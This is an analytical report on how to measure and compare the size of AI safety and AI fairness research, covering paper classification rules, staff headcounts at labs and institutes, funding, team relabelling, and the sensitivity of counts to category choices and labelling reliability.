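The severity of the harm also affects where developers should set the threshold. Suppose a score p is the true probability that a request is dangerous, B is the cost of blocking a harmless request, and M is the cost of missing a dangerous one. Blocking is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)B, so the best threshold is

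B / (B + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold should be 0.2. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.01, and the filter will block many more harmless requests. Most of those might come from biology students and security engineers. If the filter also blocks second-language writers more often, a frontier safety measure will have created a fairness problem. The dialect studies don't show whether this happens, because they tested filters for abuse, sexual content and similar material.

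### How *Whose Safety?* files this work

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro generally classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics. The exceptions are papers that study bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, for example through guardrails, harmlessness tests or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses).

These rules work well for a paper on stereotypes in chatbot replies or one on blocking dangerous requests, but Achara and Chhabra's paper is harder to classify. It could go under ethics because it measures unequal treatment, or under safety because it studies guardrails. Each paper gets only one class, so either choice leaves one of these topics unrecorded.

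Silva and Oduro found that, of the 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, 245 used only ethics vocabulary to describe the harm, 3 used safety vocabulary or both, and 6 used neither. The ethics group includes papers on detoxification, toxicity classifiers and alignment training that found these methods harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English.

The count is fairly reliable. A second language model gave the same label to 96% of the papers that both models classified as race-focused, and a human reviewer chose the original label in all 11 disagreements. Cohen's kappa was only 0.46, but kappa is often low when nearly every paper has the same label.

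It's harder to explain why safety vocabulary is so rare. Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. On this reading, the field of AI safety inherits the same idea of whose suffering counts as a catastrophe, so harm to Black people is called "bias" even when the field's own tools cause it.

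A simpler explanation, that authors use the vocabulary of the places where they publish, can be only part of the answer. Three ethics conferences, where ethics vocabulary is expected, published 139 of the 254 papers. But only nine papers in the entire set didn't use that vocabulary, and at least one of those appeared at an ethics conference. So at least 107 of the 115 papers published elsewhere (93%) also described racial harm in ethics terms.

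A broader version of this explanation is more plausible. Most of those 115 papers appeared at conferences on language processing, where researchers had studied "bias" for years before safety became a large topic. "Bias" is also the more exact word for a filter that makes more mistakes with one dialect. Xu and colleagues write that developers detoxify models "with safety in mind" and that the results hurt "equity". They describe the aim in safety terms and the harm in ethics terms, which seems a reasonable description of their findings.

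The vocabulary count fits both explanations. A better test would compare papers on filters that wrongly block African American English with papers on filters that wrongly block, say, medical questions. If authors at the same conferences called only the medical problem a safety failure, that would strongly support Silva and Oduro's reading.

### A rule that allows two labels

A survey from 2021, which Sabadin and colleagues cite, divides the research by type of error: wrongly silencing minority groups is a fairness problem, and missing abuse is a safety problem. But misses can be unfair as well, as the results for Arabic and Hindi show. Sabadin and colleagues also argue that both errors have the same cause, since classifiers judge text by its words instead of by what the writer is doing with them. It's therefore better to classify papers by the harm their main results measure:

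1. Mark every paper on filters, guard models and similar tools as "content safeguards", whatever its field, just as papers on RLHF get the mark "alignment training".
2. Label the paper "AI safety, broad sense" if its main results concern abusive or otherwise harmful output from an AI system, or how reliably a safeguard detects harmful content passing through one.
3. Label it "frontier safety" instead if the content could contribute to a catastrophe, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks.
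4. Label it "fairness" if its main results compare wrongful blocks, misses or loss of quality between social groups, dialects or languages.
5. Give it both a safety label and a fairness label if the abstract reports a main result of each kind. One label is enough if the other subject appears only as background or as a routine check.

Filters for comments written by people are an exception because the abuse comes from people, not from an AI system. A paper that only makes such a filter more accurate gets neither label, but one that studies whether the filter treats dialects unequally counts as fairness.

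| Work | Label or labels |
|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, toxic output from language models | AI safety, broad sense |
| Xu and colleagues, harm to minority language from detoxification | Fairness |
| Welbl and colleagues, toxicity reduction and its effects on minorities | AI safety, broad sense, and fairness |
| Achara and Chhabra, fairness and robustness of moderation services | AI safety, broad sense, and fairness |
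| A weapons filter tested only for accuracy | Frontier safety |
| A weapons filter tested for accuracy and for wrongful blocks by dialect | Frontier safety and fairness |

As with RLHF papers, a paper with two labels counts as half a paper in each field, unless the goal is to count every paper that deals with fairness.

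## Counting people and money when teams carry mixed labels

People who count researchers tend to count whole teams or organisations and classify everyone by the team's name, because companies rarely publish how each employee divides their time. Papers are easier to divide between two fields, since anyone can do it after reading them.

### An estimate of 1,100 people

In the best-known headcount of the safety field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. He looked for organisations with Google Search and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers by looking at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's publications, then making what he calls "an intuitive guess".

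His technical list has 604 FTEs at organisations that were active in 2025. He gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon aren't on his technical or non-technical list. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50 technical FTEs, more than any company, and another 25 on the non-technical list.

Labels matter most in the non-technical list. It includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are usually classed as AI ethics organisations. It also includes 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, although a researcher there told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks he had in mind. Without AI Now, Ada Lovelace and three-quarters of the Cambridge centre, the list would be about a tenth shorter. But it omits Data & Society and the Algorithmic Justice League, which also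 work on AI ethics, so it counts neither safety alone nor safety and ethics together.

McAleese said he included organisations that contribute significantly to research on the safety of very advanced AI, or to non-technical work like governance and advocacy. Almost any group that campaigns about AI could qualify under the second criterion. Someone who compares his total with a count of ethics organisations would probably count AI Now in both.

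McAleese's growth figures need even more care. In 2022 he estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, so the non-technical field seems to have grown fivefold in three years. Much of that increase comes from a more complete list of organisations. His table of non-technical organisations adds up to 489 people (he rounds to 500), and 294 of them work at organisations that already existed in 2022. If every organisation has always had its present size, as McAleese assumes, the field grew by only two-thirds, from 294 to 489. The real growth was probably faster, because most organisations start small.

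### What readers objected to

Several readers thought the total was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, put the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, not 10. This reader also pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the word, and that Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. Another reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

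A third reader asked why the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, judging partly from their research agendas. He conceded that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, and that together they might add up to a significant number of full-time equivalents.

A more general objection was that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, so he seemed to keep discovering people who had been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the reader argued, the true figure for 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. A change in method weakens this argument. In the 2022 model, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while in the 2025 model it has its full size from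 its founding. That change alone raises the figures for earlier years without finding anyone new. The corrections to particular organisations are better evidence of an undercount.

The closest thing to a 2026 update covers only four companies. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety, but they declined to answer. Olson then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working on safety, about 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure.

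For the same four companies, McAleese counts 85 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs, all at the first three. Hiring may explain some of the difference, since the counts are about six months apart, but the categories also differ. Glass.ai included security and work on preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also included temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), which seems inconsistent with Olson's description of all 373 as working full time.

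OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all complained that 373 was too low but wouldn't supply a better figure. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". Nobody outside the company can check this, though it may well be true, and an employee who considers safety while building a product isn't equivalent to a full-time safety researcher.

### Microsoft's 350, or 129, or 400

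Microsoft has published more about its staff than those four companies. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, reported in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. They worked in policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions.

A year later the company reported 400 people, more than half of them full time. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) noted that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires. The total rose by only 14%, but the number working full time rose by at least 55%, from 129 to more than 200.

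To turn such figures into FTEs, one needs the share of their time that the part-timers spend on the work. If a team has N people, F of them full time, and the others spend an average share s of their time on it, then

FTE = F + s(N − F)

Microsoft had about 240 FTEs in 2023 and at least 300 in 2024 if s = 0.5, or about 173 and 240 if s = 0.2. Microsoft hasn't published s, so both values of s are guesses.

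Adding Microsoft to McAleese's estimate changes the world total considerably. The table starts from his 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The last two rows also replace his figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's count, which includes xAI.

| What the total includes | People or FTEs | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's organisations | 1,104 | – |
| Adding Microsoft's 129 full-time staff of 2023 | 1,233 | 12% |
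| Adding 300 FTEs at Microsoft in 2024 | 1,404 | 27% |
| Adding all 400 people at Microsoft in 2024 | 1,504 | 36% |
| Using Glass.ai's count, without Microsoft | 1,372 | 24% |
| Using Glass.ai's count and 300 FTEs at Microsoft | 1,672 | 51% |

Including one company because of its label can therefore raise the field's estimated size by more than a third. The totals that include Microsoft are not better estimates, though, because "responsible AI" is a different category from the one McAleese used.

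*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group worried about catastrophic risk, starts from about 300 FTEs, at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. The group complained that some of what the company had described as responsible AI was help for natural scientists, and some was closer to market research, such as a study of when programmers find code suggestions helpful. The words "catastrophe", "weapon" and "danger" didn't appear in the company's 40-page report.

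The missing words show that Microsoft wasn't presenting its programme as protection against catastrophe, but some of the 400 may still have worked on that. The complaint about product research is a good one, though, and a fairness researcher could make it too, because someone who studies whether programmers like an Excel tool shouldn't be counted in either total.

The programme looks even broader in Microsoft's later reports. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a responsible AI community made up of a central office, a network of "champions" in the company's divisions, engineers, researchers and the team that attacks its AI systems to find weaknesses. Microsoft's six principles include fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety.

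Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives no staff total in its account of people and processes. The company does give activity figures for the programme, including nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Its tests now cover both how fairly a model represents people and abilities useful in biology research, and its rules for the most advanced models cover loss of control. One research group, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, publishes work on how to measure AI systems' abilities, behaviour and risks in general. That work could serve any of the fields, but someone counting by name would probably put the group under alignment.

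### How a label can move while the work stays put

Suppose a company has an "AI ethics" team of 30 people who look for bias and an "AI safety" team of 20 who test for dangerous abilities. It merges them into a "responsible AI" team of 50, and everyone keeps the same job. A search for "responsible AI" now finds 50 more people, while a search for "ethics" finds 30 fewer and a search for "safety" finds 20 fewer. If the company instead moves the 30 ethics staff into its product teams, none of the three searches finds them, even if they still look for bias.

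In 2022 Microsoft moved some members of its Ethics and Society team into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Mackie, in *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*, reports that the company let those seven go and absorbed the majority of the team elsewhere. Nobody has published how much ethics work the people who moved did afterwards. Crampton confirmed the closure in the same post that announced 350 responsible AI staff, a number she said had grown since 2017. A count of ethics teams would therefore have fallen while a count of responsible AI staff rose.

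Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. It moved most of the members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure, and said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Subtracting the whole team from a count of fairness researchers would therefore be a mistake, though the members may have had less time for fairness work after the move. McAleese's tables list only one Meta group, an alignment and safety group founded in 2025, so his method counts nobody at Meta for the years when the Responsible AI team existed.

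In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power. Within a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team, ending that commitment. The company said it was integrating the remaining members into its other research. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor, to continue the same kind of work, so his move lowered OpenAI's count and raised Anthropic's without changing the world total.

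Governments have also changed labels. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test advanced models, but a search for organisations with "safety" in their names would have missed 85 of McAleese's FTEs in 2025, 75 in Britain and 10 in the United States.

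The British government changed the institute's scope as well as its name. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks. If anyone there had been working on bias, that work was no longer within its scope, while most of the rest continued under the new name. In this report's terms, the institute moved from AI safety in the broad sense towards frontier safety. A count of fairness research that had never included the institute would show no change.

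In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to a Platformer report cited by the newsletter Memorandum. "Mission alignment" could equally mean alignment research or keeping a company's staff to its stated purpose, so someone would have to know what the members did before subtracting them from any count. Team heads also leave without their teams closing. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same month, which on its own reduces a headcount by one.

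### What companies call safety

Headcounts of "safety staff" depend on what companies mean by safety, and companies use the word very broadly. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents, mostly announcements and opinion pieces, that they had collected from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by July 2025. They coded each text first for its topic and then for how its language made the company seem trustworthy.

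The companies described risks ranging from toxic language and bias to bioweapons and systems that deceive their operators. They also divided responsibility for safety among many parties. Google treated companies and developers as the first defense against misuse but wanted governments to give concrete guidance, and its policy on prohibited uses gave users some of the responsibility. De and colleagues distinguish this shared responsibility from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify actual harm, and found that the companies left accountability vague.

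The same vagueness affects headcounts. If safety is everyone's responsibility, a company can describe almost any employee as contributing to it and reject any outside count as too low. Anthropic's objection to the figure of 119 is an example.

De and colleagues found a broad concept of safety partly because of how they searched. They looked for "trust", "responsibility", "transparency" and three other terms as well as "safety", and kept relevant documents that never used the word "safety". But there is other evidence that these companies include bias in what they mean by safety. According to *Brainrot* (2026), discrimination and hate speech have been a primary safety concern for developers of generative AI from the beginning. Some of a lab's safety staff may therefore be doing fairness work.

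The word "responsible" can mislead in the opposite direction. Anthropic has a "Responsible Scaling Team", named after its policy on catastrophic risks from more powerful models. Someone who counts every team with "responsible" in its name as an ethics team would group a frontier safety team with fairness researchers.

### Two rankings of companies

Published research lets us compare companies without relying on team names, but it gives a very different answer about who does the work. ETO, which defines safety broadly, ranks companies by the number of articles with at least one of their employees as an author. The table compares ETO's figures for 2019–2024 with McAleese's FTE figures, which combine technical and non-technical staff.

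| Company | Safety articles | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 40 (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 326 | none listed |
| IBM | 241 | none listed |
| Amazon | 194 | none listed |
| Meta | 124 | 5 |
| Anthropic | not in the top ten | 40 |
| OpenAI | not in the top ten | 25 |

The tenth-ranked company, Baidu, has 76 articles, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't have more than that in ETO's data. Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, has 93. Under a broad definition, any large company that tests whether its systems work reliably gets credit. Anthropic may also rank low because scholarly databases can miss the research on its website.

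Counting citations reduces the lead of some companies, but not Google's. Google's articles averaged about 200 citations each, compared with 100 for Microsoft's and 45 for IBM's.

A narrower definition leaves far fewer papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers work on making AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. It counts 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined between January 2022 and July 2024.

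Another ranking compares shares instead of totals. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to estimate from each title alone whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Anthropic's safety share had clearly fallen since 2023, OpenAI's was rising, and DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke concluded that someone judging only by recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally, although Anthropic has a much stronger reputation for safety.

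A reader pointed out that Anthropic posts many of its alignment results on a separate site, which Finke hadn't searched. Finke accepted the correction and planned a second version. The omission could account for some of the decline in safety's share of Anthropic's research, if more of its safety work had moved to that site over time. DeepMind publishes a great deal of research on biology and other sciences, which lowers safety's share of its output even if its safety team is large.

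The critics' main point was that labs publish little of the work that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected the successful results to appear after about six months, but they replied that labs rarely share them at all. Suppose a lab has 20 safety researchers who publish everything and 80 capabilities researchers who publish a tenth of their work. If everyone produces the same amount, safety makes up 20 of every 28 publications, or 71%, although only 20% of the researchers work on it. If the lab stops publishing capabilities research altogether, safety's share of publications rises to 100% with no change in staffing.

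Neither ranking is a good guide to which company makes the most effort. ETO's ranking favours large companies with many researchers who publish in the ordinary way, and Finke's favours companies that keep their capabilities research secret. ETO's figures are still useful because they show how much broad safety research takes place at companies that McAleese leaves out.

### Money

Funding is easiest to compare when one funder has paid for both fields and stated what each payment was for, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has. In 2019 the NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the NSF opened a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, with support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a great deal of work on catastrophic risk. The totals match, but they are four years apart, and the second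 programme covered safety in the broad sense, including ordinary failures of machine learning. They don't show that the two fields receive equal funding, even from the NSF, which also pays for both through its general grants.

Many announcements can't be used because the category is too wide. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Some of that money could go to fairness, some to safety, and some to jobs or democracy. Counting all of it as fairness funding would make the fairness total ten times as large as the programme with Amazon, and that decision would almost entirely determine the result.

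Promises also differ from spending. OpenAI's offer of 20% of its computing power would probably have been a far larger contribution to alignment than most grants. But the company dissolved the team meant to receive it within a year, so counting the full promise as spending on alignment would have been wrong.

Even accurate spending figures are not enough to work out how many people are doing the research. If a company researcher costs $500,000 a year and a doctoral student costs $100,000, then $10 million pays for 20 of the first or 100 of the second. Frontier safety research often takes place at companies and needs a lot of computing, while much fairness research takes place at universities. The same money could therefore buy less labour in safety, in which case safety would look larger relative to fairness when measured in dollars than in FTEs.

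### What to ask before counting a team

Suppose a company reports a responsible AI team of 50 people. Twenty work on the team full time and 30 work on it one day a week, which makes 26 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Ten of those FTEs go to checking that products comply with the law, seven to studying bias, five to privacy, and four to testing whether models can help with weapons. A count of research effort should therefore include seven FTEs under fairness and four under frontier safety, rather than 50 under either.

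Few companies will supply such a breakdown unprompted, but these questions would produce most of it:

1. What did the members actually work on over the past three months, and for what share of their time? A job title or the name of the team isn't an answer.
2. Does the total include part-timers, contractors, temporary fellows or staff whose main job is elsewhere?
3. How much of the work is research, and how much is reviewing products, writing policy or training colleagues? All of it may be valuable, but papers and grants mostly measure the first.
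4. What was the team called a year ago, and where did its members come from? If the company moved them from another team, did their work change?
5. Has another organisation already counted the same people? A fellow at a company may also appear on the list of the programme that placed them there.
6. What share of the team's work does the company publish, and does it publish research on capabilities at the same rate?
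7. How much money and computing did the team use last year, as opposed to what the company had promised it?

If the company answers only the second question, the team can still count toward a total for "responsible AI", but not toward one for safety or fairness.

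## Testing how far a comparison depends on the categories

Even if a company answered all seven questions, two careful people could still categorize some of its work differently, as they could with papers. If a count comes with subtotals, readers can use simple arithmetic to check whether the disagreement is large enough to change the result.

The general method is multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, applied it to a study that found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. They varied six decisions, such as which keywords identify an article about China, and got 144 combinations. All 144 estimates were positive, though some were too uncertain to rule out zero.

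For a comparison of research fields whose definitions, unit and period are already fixed, the procedure could be:

1. List the blocks of disputed work and the size of each.
2. Move one block at a time, leaving the others where they were, and recalculate the ratio.
3. Move blocks together where one person could consistently hold both views.
4. Report the lowest and highest ratios, and say which choices produce them.

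Each change to the categories needs a reason that a sensible opponent would accept. Otherwise, anyone can make the range of results as wide as they like. Linde and colleagues point out that picking the "important" combinations gives researchers another choice to abuse, so they recommend registering the list in advance.

### Moving the blocks in Silva's count

Silva gave each of the 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from 2020–2025 one main subdomain. There are 0.52 safety papers for every ethics paper. Comparing safety with only the 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination raises the ratio to 1.23.

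Some people would file much of the work in the 398 alignment training papers under capabilities, so an obvious test is to remove them. Safety then has 1,784 papers, which ties it with fairness. Removing all 398 is extreme, though, because Silva puts alignment training in a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning", so they may include work on making models lose dangerous knowledge, which is hard to describe as capabilities research.

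Interpretability is a larger group, with 761 papers. Someone who regards most of it as basic science could leave it out too, leaving 1,023 safety papers, or 0.58 for each fairness paper.

Even that total covers much more than alignment, because it includes 422 papers on red-teaming and 127 on adversarial robustness. A narrow alignment set would contain alignment training (398 papers), scalable oversight (113), agent foundations (37), scheming and deception (14), model organisms (3) and control (2). Agent foundations is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason, and model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The six categories add up to 567 papers, or 0.32 alignment papers for each fairness paper.

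| Question | Papers compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Is there less frontier safety research than AI ethics research? | 2,182 and 4,226 | 0.52 |
| Is there less frontier safety research than fairness research? | 2,182 and 1,778 | 1.23 |
| The same, if alignment training is capabilities research | 1,784 and 1,778 | 1.00 |
| The same, if interpretability is basic science as well | 1,023 and 1,778 | 0.58 |
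| Is there less alignment research than fairness research? | 567 and 1,778 | 0.32 |
| The same, without alignment training | 169 and 1,778 | 0.10 |
| Is there less alignment research than research on stereotypes and social bias? | 567 and 690 | 0.82 |

The claim that "alignment gets less attention than bias" could refer to any of the last three rows, and their results differ by a factor of eight. The last row uses only Silva's subdomain for representational harms and social bias. It leaves out 883 papers on allocative fairness, which concerns who gets things like jobs and loans, and 205 on systems that work worse for some groups. This row is the best match for claims about biased chatbot replies, but a poor match for claims about discrimination in general.

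Which category choice matters most depends on the comparison. For frontier safety against fairness, it is whether to count interpretability, which makes up 35% of the safety papers. Counting privacy and surveillance (976 papers) with fairness has an equally large effect, lowering the ratio of safety to fairness papers from 1.23 to 0.79. Narrow alignment already excludes interpretability, and alignment training makes up 70% of its papers. Alignment research is therefore a third the size of fairness research if RLHF is counted and a tenth if it is not, although the same choice only moderately changes the size of safety research.

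Some category choices have little effect on the comparison. Silva puts 67 papers on algorithmic and bias audits and 18 on anti-discrimination law in categories other than fairness. Adding them to fairness would lower the ratio only from 1.23 to 1.17. Moving all 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations from safety to fairness would lower it from 1.23 to 1.12, but many of those papers probably aren't about bias, and moving only the ones that are would have a smaller effect.

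The choice of period can matter more than the choice of categories. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout, so there were about 485 fairness papers in 2025, compared with 1,282 on safety, a ratio of 2.6. Without interpretability and monitoring, which made up 32.5% of safety papers that year, the ratio is still 1.8. Removing alignment training as well would produce a tie only if about 380 of the 398 alignment training papers from all six years dated from 2025. Safety's lead over fairness in 2025 therefore depends much less on the categories than its lead over the whole period does. Safety would probably lose its 2025 lead only if someone excluded alignment training as well as interpretability and monitoring, and also counted privacy as fairness.

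If alignment training, interpretability and privacy can each be classified in two ways, there are eight possible ratios, from 0.37 to 1.23. Safety clearly leads in one, ties in another and trails in six. Those six don't imply a 75% chance that safety is the smaller field, because adding choices to the list could change the proportion. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between using a multiverse analysis to see the spread of estimates and using it to see which choices drive them, and argues that the usual graphs serve the second purpose badly. For research counts, it is more useful to report how each choice affects the ratio than to report the spread, because a reader who has already decided how to classify interpretability can ignore half the ratios.

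### How reliable the labels are

Moving blocks of papers between categories is informative only if each block contains the right papers. The table gives the full results of Silva's check with a second language model.

| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper as safety or ethics, or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Choose one of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 |
| Choose the group of subdomains | 85% | 0.83 |
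| Does the abstract mention harm to people? | 85% | 0.70 |
| Is safety or ethics a main purpose of the paper? | 85% | 0.46 |

The last three decisions have the same rate of agreement but very different kappas. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula for kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one coder says yes to a share a of the papers and the other to a share b, then for a yes-or-no question

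Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two coders picking at random from many subdomain groups will rarely pick the same one, so 85% agreement on the group is impressive. On the question about a paper's main purpose, Silva's model labeled 77% of the papers "yes". If the second model had also labeled 77% "yes", chance agreement would be 65%, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.58.

The published kappa is lower than that, which suggests that the second model was more lenient. If it said yes to about 91%, chance agreement is 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 = 0.72, and

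κ = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

Most of the disagreements would then be papers that the second model would have kept and Silva's model removed.

A dominant label can lower kappa much further than this. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three people classify 57 medical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. They recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.88 for these trials. Silva also reports an AC1 of 0.79 for the main-purpose question.

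That number is less reassuring than it looks. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against reading AC1 on the scale used for kappa. A second coder that simply said yes to every paper would still agree with Silva's model on 77% of them, with an AC1 of 0.71 but a kappa of 0. This step is meant to find the minority of papers that don't belong, so kappa is the better guide here, even if it's a harsh one.

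One of the study's authors also labelled all 131 disagreements, on 124 papers, from the titles and abstracts. These labels matched Silva's model in 96 cases (73%) and the second model in 35. On the main-purpose question, they matched Silva's model in 29 of 34 cases. Silva's model did worse on whether to keep a paper at all, matching the labels in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, it kept papers that it should have dropped, such as those using "bias" in a statistical sense. The later step was meant to remove papers like these.

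This evidence is useful, but nobody checked the papers on which the two models agreed, and two models can easily make the same mistake. Agreement also doesn't show that a definition is good. The two people who checked Roytburg and Miller's filter reached a kappa of 0.925, yet Silva put only about a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers under safety.

### The 69-paper lead in 2025

Moving just 35 of Silva's 2025 papers from safety to ethics would reverse safety's lead. At the six-year rates, Silva's model would have classified about 3,260 papers from 2025 by main purpose, and the second model would have classified about 490 of them differently. If the human check is a good guide, Silva's model was wrong about some 70 of those. Nearly all of these errors would have to favour safety to erase the lead, which is unlikely. But this estimate leaves out the papers that Silva's model should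 have dropped at the start and the mistakes that both models made.

The comparison is more sensitive to changes in how the categories are defined than to coding errors. Privacy made up about 22% of ethics papers, or roughly 270 in 2025. Excluding it would widen safety's lead to more than 330 papers. Excluding interpretability and monitoring from safety instead would put ethics ahead by about 350. It therefore still seems right to treat the 2025 figures as a tie.

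*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust close results. The study used 18 language models to label texts for 2,361 social science hypotheses. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the error rate approached 70% when the true result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Today's models are probably more accurate, but a given number of labelling mistakes is still most likely to change the conclusion when the results are close.

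Mistakes that lean in one direction can distort a comparison more than a larger number of random ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a medical study in which the true effect of a drug was 1.0. A coder who was right 85% of the time and made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. Two coders who were right about 94% of the time, but who missed side effects more often in one group of patients, gave 0.37 and 1.43. A coder who often mistakes work on chatbot bias for safety research could therefore distort a comparison of safety and fairness more than a coder who makes more mistakes but spreads them evenly across both fields.

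Errors can distort growth too, even if the coder never changes. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of safety papers and wrongly marks 2% of all other papers as safety. Among 10,000 papers of which 100 are about safety, it counts 90 + 198 = 288. If the number of safety papers rises to 500, it counts 450 + 190 = 640. Safety research has grown fivefold, but the count has only slightly more than doubled. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) notes that simple counting of this kind is unbiased at only one true share, which here is one paper in six. Someone who knows both error rates can correct the result:

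true share = (counted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the larger count, this gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05, which is right.

False positives probably don't distort Silva's growth figures much. The classifier labelled only 0.5% of papers as safety in 2020, so even if every one of those labels was wrong, its false positive rate that year was at most about 0.5%. That is far too low to explain a share of 6.4% in 2025, unless the classifier was much less accurate on newer papers.

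### Work that belongs to two fields

So far each paper has had one label. Suppose instead that a conference accepts ten papers: three on safety alone, five on fairness alone and two on both.

| Counting method | Safety | Fairness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label, shared papers go to fairness | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Single label, shared papers go to safety | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Multiple labels, each shared paper counts fully in both | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
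| Fractional, each shared paper counts as half in both | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

Multiple labels are best for counting how many papers deal with a subject at all. The totals then add up to 12, so they are not shares of the ten papers. Fractional counting keeps the total at ten and is better for comparing the sizes of fields.

The same problem arises when counting papers with several authors. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, recommend fractional counting for comparing citations between fields, because full counting favours fields where co-authorship is common. Singh et al., in *Publication Counting Method & Subject Selection Can Vary the Outcomes*, traced differences between two official reports that used the same database to two choices: whether to count whole papers or fractions, and which subjects to include.

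Equal fractions can still be unfair. If nine of a paper's ten authors work at one university and the tenth at another, Waltman and van Eck think it more reasonable to divide the credit 0.9 to 0.1 than in half. A paper on deception with one short test for gender bias is similarly unbalanced. Coders could estimate the proportions, but they would probably disagree often, whereas anyone can reproduce an equal split.

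Papers whose category is disputed can also be split between two categories. If half of each alignment training paper counts as capabilities, Silva's safety total becomes 1,983, or 1.12 safety papers for each fairness paper. The ratio is 1.23 if those papers count entirely as safety and 1.00 if they count entirely as capabilities.

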